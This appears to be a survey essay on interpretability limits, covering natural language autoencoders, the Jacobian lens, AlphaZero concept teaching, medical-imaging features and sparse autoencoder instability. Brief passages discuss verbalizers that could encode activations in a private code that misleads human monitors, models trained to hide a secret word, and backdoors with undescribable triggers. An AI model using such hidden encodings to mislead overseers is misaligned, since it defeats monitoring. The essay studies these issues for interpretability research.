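Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance to the trade-off. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to work out, to any precision, how probable each output is for each input. Let |e| be the length of such an explanation and C(Y | X) the length of the shortest program that produces the true output Y from the input X. Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the true outputs. Apart from terms that grow no faster than a logarithm, they prove that

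E[log perplexity] + |e| ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

Roughly, anyone with a completely faithful explanation of a system could use its predictions to write each true output in a short code. The explanation and the code together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If the shortest descriptions average 8,000 bits and the codes average 3,000 (the system's log-perplexity), the explanation needs at least about 5,000 bits. A system therefore can't both perform well in a complicated enough environment and have a short, completely faithful explanation.

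Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, which an optimist can accept. The inequality is also less demanding than it looks for systems that give short answers. Copying out an answer is always one way to describe it, so the right-hand side can't be much larger than the length of a typical answer, and 5,000 bits is less than a page of text. Suzuki and Wang also point out that people may not be able to understand an explanation even if it is short.

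Even a short explanation may be very hard to find or check. Artificial neurons can act as "and", "or" and "not", so an engineer can turn any logical formula into a network. Finding out whether any input activates a particular neuron can then require finding out whether the formula can be true. That problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking the claim "this neuron responds only to French" is hard for the same reason, because the claim means that no input in any other language activates the neuron. These are worst cases, and trained networks may be much easier to check. Since the difficulty would arise even for a concept as ordinary as French, it is not evidence that a concept is alien to humans.

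### Turning activations into English

None of these theorems shows how much of a real network's state people can put into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tried to measure this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used two modified copies of the language model they were studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from a single layer and position, inserted where a word would normally enter, and writes a description of it in English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. The team trained the two copies together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of a dictionary of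 directions.

The score is the share of variance explained. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The team first trained both copies using summaries of the text before each activation, which typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. After joint training, the scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, using descriptions of under 500 tokens.

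In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affected what the model wrote next.

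So a few hundred words can capture more than half of the variation in a very long list of numbers. But at 500 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in anything much longer. Nobody could read all the descriptions, even if each one were clear and correct.

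### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to single out an activation and still be wrong about it. Similarly, "the man drinking a martini" may pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the text correctly describes 70% of what the activation represents.

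The descriptions in Anthropic's study often contain false details. For example, one wrongly stated that a passage about Korean history mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Deleting false claims related to the passage tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so a false claim can improve the reconstruction while misinforming a human reader.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing. The scores would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead readers. Anthropic's team found little sign of such a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions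 or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. Denamganaï found some private conventions in one of the two autoencoders tested, but these didn't explain the experiments' main problem, that the descriptions were too vague to rule out false accounts.

In these experiments, automated readers used the descriptions to choose between different accounts of a conversation. Denamganaï scored them on a scale from 0%, their result with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect result. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 58 to 74% when they only had to work out which conversation an activation came from. When the task was to tell a true account from fluent rivals with one or two false claims, a language model acting as judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for a second model, Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions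 mostly conveyed the right topic, but not enough detail to show which claims about it were true.

### Where the missing information goes

The missing 20 to 40% of the variance may include things that human concepts fit. Denamganaï also had the two models answer multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the hint never appeared in the descriptions. "The hint caused this answer" is a plain English sentence, so a lack of human concepts can't explain its omission.

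Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest three ordinary reasons why a description might omit something:

- The activation may not contain the information. They suspect this is why further training didn't make the descriptions more revealing about the age of a blog's author.
- The information may be there but do little to improve the reconstruction, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written. Later they became worse, even as the reconstructions continued to improve.
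- Training may reward the verbalizer for including the information, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet.

A tool can miss a familiar concept if it is applied to the wrong layer of a network. Bazzani and Mossing tested versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a particular word secret. For six of the words, including "moon" and "ship", the autoencoder revealed the secret more reliably when applied to an earlier layer than to the layer it had been trained on.

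A model may be unable to report information that can still be expressed in words. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an author's age group, a book's historical period and a writer's native language when given the autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when given the original texts. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better from the texts alone, so the answers could be expressed in words.

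Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other techniques can detect it, but whoever planted the trigger could describe it. These cases show that a low score is poor evidence for alien concepts. They don't rule out such concepts in the missing part of an activation, and even a small missing part could matter a great deal.

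### Activity that is ready to become words

Another study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures something narrower, which is how much of an activation is ready to influence the model's choice of words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a simple question. If we change an activation slightly, how do the numbers in the last layer change, both at the same position and at later ones? The researchers averaged the answer over many positions in a thousand prompts, so that it would reflect what an activation generally does and not its role in one text:

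J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

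For instance, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Ordinary words could describe the calculation, even though the model wrote only the copied sentence.

The lens gives each token a direction in the activations, and about 25 of these directions are active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. The researchers also took the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about" a named concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. The token directions typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance in what was left.

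That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the part made up of token directions for the corresponding part of another item, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93% had this effect in only 5% of trials. Removing the active token directions also reduced performance on multi-step reasoning, to near zero in the strongest version, but hardly affected the model's ability to judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. As with the complicated rule in Lampinen and colleagues' network, a feature's share of the variance indicates little about its importance.

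The 10% figure is compatible with the autoencoder's 60 to 80% because the two methods measure different things. The autoencoder's score depends on how well another network can rebuild the activation from a paragraph. The Jacobian lens finds activity that tends to make the model output particular tokens. A sentence such as "the next word must be a plural noun" could help a great deal in rebuilding an activation, even if that activation doesn't make the model more likely to output "plural" or "noun".

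This is also why the other 90% need not be beyond human description. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found that the features the lens didn't capture mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, much of which has ordinary names. In one experiment, the model read a passage about past events and correctly continued it in the past tense, though the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model's predictions fit the tense in both cases, but the label became ready for use only when the model needed it to answer the question.

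Some of the limits come from the lens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't tell whether those layers lack the kind of content it is meant to detect or the lens fails to detect it. The basic lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by building a direction from the text of a longer phrase and comparing it with the activation. That would help with a familiar concept that has a long name, but someone or something still has to propose the phrase.

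## Can people learn concepts that a machine discovered?

A concept that nobody can describe well may still be teachable by example. Researchers can check this by showing people examples of a concept a network has learned, then testing them on new cases. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They tried to teach the players new ideas without naming them, unlike neologism training, which gives a model a new word.

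### Finding ideas that players might lack

AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. Researchers looking for new concepts therefore needed a way to avoid rediscovering what players already know.

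Lisa Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), describes how she and her colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from varied openings, then selected 3,974 positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. Both versions played better than any human, so an idea that accounted for their different choices might be one that people lack.

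For each position, the team compared the best line of play with worse lines that the search had considered. If an idea lies behind the best line, some direction in the activations should be stronger along that line than along the others. Let z⁺_t be the activations after t moves of the best line and z⁻_t the activations after t moves of a worse one. The method looks for the direction v that solves this problem:

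minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t

Minimising the sum tends to set most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A list of all zeros would also meet the condition, so it has to be excluded.) Suppose a layer had two neurons, with activations (2, 5) on the good line and (3, 1) on the poor one. The direction (0, 1) gives 5 on the good line and 1 on the poor one, so it meets the condition. The direction (1, 0) gives 2 and 3, so it does not. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

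The team first tested the method on concepts that players already know. For themes from a standard set of strategic puzzles, the conditions held in 90–92% of new examples. Strengthening the direction for a theme also made AlphaZero choose the corresponding moves more often. These results are good evidence that the method can find real concepts, though the test covered only familiar ones.

### Two filters

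Many of the directions stood for known concepts or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each direction, the team collected other positions, called prototypes, that met the same conditions. They chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

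In the reported examples, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But students taught with prototypes evidently learned something more general than the one concept, because they also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did.

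This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the rule for choosing a student that didn't already know the concept, so some of the removed candidates may have been teachable.

The second filter was for novelty. The team recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The team then tried to rebuild each candidate from the same number of basic directions taken from each set:

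novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A candidate passed the second filter only if the result was positive for every number of basic directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty score depends on what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. Schut points out that people often avoid complicated positions, or choose moves that will trouble a human opponent, while AlphaZero searches for the best move. A player might understand an idea but avoid it in serious games because it is too risky.

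### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players all held or had held a world championship title. In the first phase, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's line of play. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

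| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The article prints the last player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages in the thesis fit 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. An error that small would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But given how many scores rose, stayed the same and fell, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies. The team describes the result as a proof of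 concept.

The more serious problem is that the experiment had no control. According to the thesis, the team never tested the players on a concept they hadn't been taught. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut replies that top players already work with chess programs regularly, so a few more examples would be unlikely to change how they search, and that such general learning would be useful anyway. Both points are reasonable, but the human experiment still needed the control that the team used for the student networks, a course of lessons on random positions. The networks improved after those lessons, which suggests that general learning can be substantial.

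Other features of the test could have hidden some learning. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. Some of the later puzzles may also have been harder than the earlier ones.

### What the players seem to have learned

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". They found many of the positions very complicated. Even after seeing one solution, a grandmaster described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

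In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, planning to retreat to the player's square afterwards. The pawn's advance justifies this apparent waste of time because it weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for only a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing after the same sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king.

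The player who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles and two in the last four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrain the opponent's. They admit it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. The player may have learned to recognise something that nobody can yet state, but two correct answers are too few to be sure.

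The team also looked for connections between the new concepts and familiar ones. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through words such as "fun" and "warmth". The concept behind the queen sacrifice was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These connections give a partial idea of the concept, but most chess plans that gain space belong to other concepts.

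In one of the failures, the concept involved giving up material for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. In the later puzzle, the player considered the correct pawn move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations favoured the move because the rook would then be badly placed. The player knew every idea involved but weighed them differently from AlphaZero, and this weighing may be what people find difficult.

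Schut suspects that many of the differences between AlphaZero and people are of this kind. Players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and keeping the king safe, which affect what they consider in a position. AlphaZero never learned these rules from people. If this is right, much of what AlphaZero has learned and people haven't may be familiar concepts applied where people wouldn't think to use them. That would be closer to Kukla's unabducibility than to a missing concept, because people have the words for the idea but their way of thinking doesn't lead them to it.

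### What the filters can't tell us

In the abstract of the study's 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support such a general claim, because the team tested people only on concepts that had first transferred to a student network. The results don't show whether people could learn the concepts that failed to transfer.

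The search was also limited to concepts that lie along a single direction, have mostly zero entries and appear in one of two layers, which together make up less than a tenth of the network. This excluded curved or widely distributed representations, which seem more likely to resist explanation. The team tested people on about 10% of the concepts it found.

Teaching a concept to a network is also a doubtful test of whether people can learn it. The student was a younger version of AlphaZero with the same architecture, so it could represent a concept in much the same way as the teacher. Schut acknowledges that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a person. The test may therefore have let through some concepts that people can't learn and excluded some that they could learn easily.

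The study therefore suggests that exceptional players can learn at least a few ideas that are rare or absent in human games, although general learning could explain some of the gain. The proportion of AlphaZero's concepts that people could learn is still unknown. The thesis is more cautious than the preprint and says that some of the knowledge in models may be fundamentally inaccessible to humans.

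A person who starts choosing the right moves may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers in the test positions, rather than the machine's concept. Schut raises this possibility and argues that it may not matter if the aim is to improve human understanding. The difference matters a great deal for explaining the network, because the two rules could give different answers in other positions.

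### Move 37 and the later layers of a chess network

The AlphaZero study identified a direction in the network and a set of positions where that direction favours the best line. AlphaGo's move 37 lacks this evidence, and the commentators' surprise at it doesn't show that the idea was hard to learn. To show that a concept lay behind the move, researchers would need to find such a direction in AlphaGo, use it to collect more positions and test whether Go players who studied some of them could solve the rest.

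Another approach is to look for where a network represents human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and outposts for knights. The probes were about 70–85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, in some cases no better than guessing. They conclude that the network's representations drift from human-like to alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

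The fall in accuracy doesn't identify any alien concept. A layer near the output may not record who controls the centre because earlier layers have already used that information to choose a move. Or the layer may still record it in a form that the probes can't detect. One of the three probes could detect more complicated patterns, but it did worse than the simpler ones, probably because it had too few examples to learn from.

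AlphaZero doesn't show the same pattern. Schut recovered strategic themes with 90–92% accuracy from layers near the end of the network, using themes from the same collection of puzzles as Lomasov and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, since one study looked at single positions and the other at sequences of moves, but it suggests that human concepts don't fade in every network that plays chess well.

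Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes trained on ordinary chess on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. The network itself plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. A seemingly general concept in a network may partly be a collection of memorised patterns, and a person who learned it faithfully would learn its limits too.

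### Can doctors learn to see what a network detects?

Medical images offer a test outside games, because networks sometimes find information in them that doctors didn't know was there. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network from 2018 that could tell men's retinas from women's. Given a photograph of each, it would correctly pick which was which 97% of the time. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports 93% on the same measure for another network, which also correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from an outside source. Clinicians knew of no feature that would explain this. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists can't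 do the task better than chance.

People already understand "male" and "female", but they don't know the visual cue that distinguishes them in these photographs. The cue might be one feature that nobody had noticed, or it might be a combination of a thousand tiny differences, which would be much harder to teach. Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues that proposed features people could use. Those features give some hope that at least part of the cue can be put into words. But none of these results shows that a doctor who studied the features, or a set of labelled examples, could then classify new photographs.

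Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 cases to predict which patients would die of the disease, without specifying which visual features it should use. In two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients, the network's scores added useful information to what doctors normally record. Standard clinical facts, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores.

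To find out what else the network was responding to, the team used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73–80% of the variation in the network's risk scores. The patches with by far the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the team called the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature alone predicted survival nearly as well as the full network.

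Five people then looked at 200 patches and said whether each one showed the feature. The three who weren't pathologists were right 90%, 93% and 95.5% of the time, and the two pathologists 87% and 90.5%. In a later study, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), pathologists learned to score whole cases for the feature. Their scores were consistent and separated patients by risk in an independent set of cases. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

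This is stronger evidence of learning than the chess study in one respect, because patients' survival is a check that doesn't depend on agreeing with the machine. But it is weaker evidence about the network's own concepts, because the groups came from a second network that judged visual similarity, and the first network may divide up the slides differently. About a fifth of the variation in the first network's scores remained unexplained, and anything people can't learn could be in that part.

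Pathologists had also described a sign they called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. According to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), SARIFA and the machine-learned tumour-adipose feature arose independently and are strikingly similar. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026), a review, treats them as an example of human expertise and machine learning reaching the same idea in different ways. Like high-low frequency detectors, the tumour-adipose feature was unfamiliar to most people but easy to describe in familiar terms. This gives some support to the expectation that networks and people will find the same useful patterns, but we can learn little from it about patterns that people would never have found.

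### Proofs found by machines

AI systems now prove mathematical statements that people had long tried and failed to prove. Unlike a direction in a network, a proof has explicit steps. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians can therefore be certain that a result is true before any of them understands why the proof uses the steps it does.

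The grandmasters faced a similar problem when they saw AlphaZero's solutions. They could easily follow each move and see that the line worked, but they still had to work out the idea that would help them in the next position. The comparable test for a proof is whether mathematicians can use its method on a problem the machine hasn't solved, or predict where the method will fail. Checking the proof doesn't test either ability. A short proof with a reusable idea may teach mathematicians a great deal, while a long one may leave them as dissatisfied as many were with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem.

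### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would choose concepts at random from those that strongly affect a model's behaviour, without first removing the ones that are hard to teach. Researchers could then estimate how many of the model's important concepts people can learn. They could still record how easily a student network learns each concept and test whether this predicts how well people learn it.

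Each person would need to study a randomly chosen set of concepts, then be tested on those and on others they hadn't studied. A second group should study equally surprising solutions that don't share a concept. If both groups improved by the same amount, they would have learned a general habit rather than the concepts. Half the participants should also get the early and late puzzles in swapped order, so that a difference in difficulty couldn't look like learning.

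The experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose people solved 25% of puzzles for concepts they hadn't studied and 46% for those they had, matching the four grandmasters' overall rates. Researchers would need about 80 puzzles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if all players and concepts were alike. The AlphaZero study used 52 puzzles in its final phase, all for concepts the players had studied. World champions have little time for such experiments, so a field with many experts might be a better choice.

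Teaching experiments could test what people learned as well as whether they scored higher. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* (2024), two teams of eye specialists independently described what the images in each machine-made group had in common. Participants could do the same after their training. Researchers could then construct cases where the participants' descriptions and the network's direction give different answers, and see which one the participants' answers match. If they matched the network's, the participants would have learned something they couldn't yet put into words.

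Finally, failure to learn a concept is weak evidence that people can't learn it unless the teaching was good. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only a few fixed examples. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their first choice was wrong. If experts still couldn't recognise a concept after months of such practice, while different kinds of networks learned it easily from the same examples, it would be a serious candidate for something people can't learn, though a better teacher might still prove otherwise.

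## Is the concept inexpressible, or is the tool at fault?

Many of the unlabelled features that researchers report come from sparse autoencoders, and an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary need not match anything the network uses as a unit. Such an entry may be hard to describe only because the autoencoder divided the activations in the wrong places. In that case, good teaching can't help anyone learn the concept, because the network doesn't have it.

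### Entries that merge, split and absorb one another

Requiring a dictionary to rebuild activations from as few entries as possible causes several faults, some of which depend on the dictionary's size. In a small dictionary, a single entry may respond to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers. Barez and colleagues explain that in a larger one, this entry may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or the new entries may just detect the token "bank" in any context. Someone who saw only the small dictionary might conclude that the network has one muddled feature when it has two clear ones.

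Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The autoencoder should use both to represent "short". But if the "short" entry also points partly in the "starts with S" direction, the autoencoder can use that entry alone. The "starts with S" entry then responds to "snake" and "sun" but not to "short", for no reason a reader of the text could see. Its label fits most examples but fails on others, as it would if the concept were beyond human description. To detect absorption, researchers train a probe on words that start with S, then look for words where the probe responds, the "starts with S" entry doesn't, and another active entry points partly in the probe's direction.

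Dictionaries can also contain several entries for nearly the same concept. If researchers suppress one of them, the others may compensate, so an important concept can seem to have no effect. Other entries are dead, meaning they almost never activate, and these can account for 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

More training data doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on 5 million to 500 million tokens of activations from three language models. The autoencoders trained on less data rebuilt the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million tokens, and often showed less absorption.

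### The same network, a different dictionary

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the entries in a 131,000-entry dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B were shared across different starts. They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

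In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted an entry as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

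Longer training reduced the share of unstable entries at first, but the share then levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared each of their smaller runs with the 500-million-token run and counted only close one-to-one matches. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of entries that matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual entries become stable.

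The unstable entries in GPT-2 mattered less than the stable ones. Because unstable entries respond less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable entries still did far more damage. The unstable entries also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable entries.

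Even so, the unstable entries weren't just noise. Individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. For example, suppose the activations in some plane are (3, 4). One dictionary might have entries along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 4. Another might have entries along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with strengths 5 and 0. Both rebuild the activations perfectly. If the network uses the plane as a whole, there may be no good answer to what any one of these four directions means.

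Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in varied directions through a 32-dimensional space and twenty lay in a single plane. Entries for the eighty recurred in nearly every run, while those for the twenty recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, though the team notes that it doesn't explain every unstable entry in a real model.

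A convincing label doesn't prove that a dictionary entry reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many entries still received automatic descriptions that scored well, although few of them recurred from run to run. Ghosh and colleagues found that feeding an autoencoder unusually varied activations improved its label scores in 79% of comparisons but made it worse at preserving the model's predictions. How easy a dictionary is to label therefore depends partly on how it was made.

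The design of the autoencoder also affects how many entries are unstable. An older kind produced almost no unstable entries in GPT-2, but it accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main kind in the study. To get both stable entries and accurate reconstructions, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several runs and kept the entries that recurred, losing almost no accuracy.

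### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In their small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben similarly argues that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts but don't store them in individual units.

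Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now gives very different figures. In modern language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, called a pole, may have a different job. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks many neurons that look muddled grew by small steps from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find no link between its inputs. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the researchers' tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding text.

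Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing information about cars there for later neurons to read. But no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested neurons in another Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. With these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token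 collection.

These tests are good because they check more than whether a label sounds right. But random text is an easy comparison, since most of it is unrelated to the neuron, and text on a neighbouring topic would be a harder test. The descriptions also work best when a neuron is strongly active, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic answer two older objections to using neurons to interpret models. The first is that models represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that researchers usually do have to change many neurons to make a model get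 a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons chosen to detect harmful text do so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

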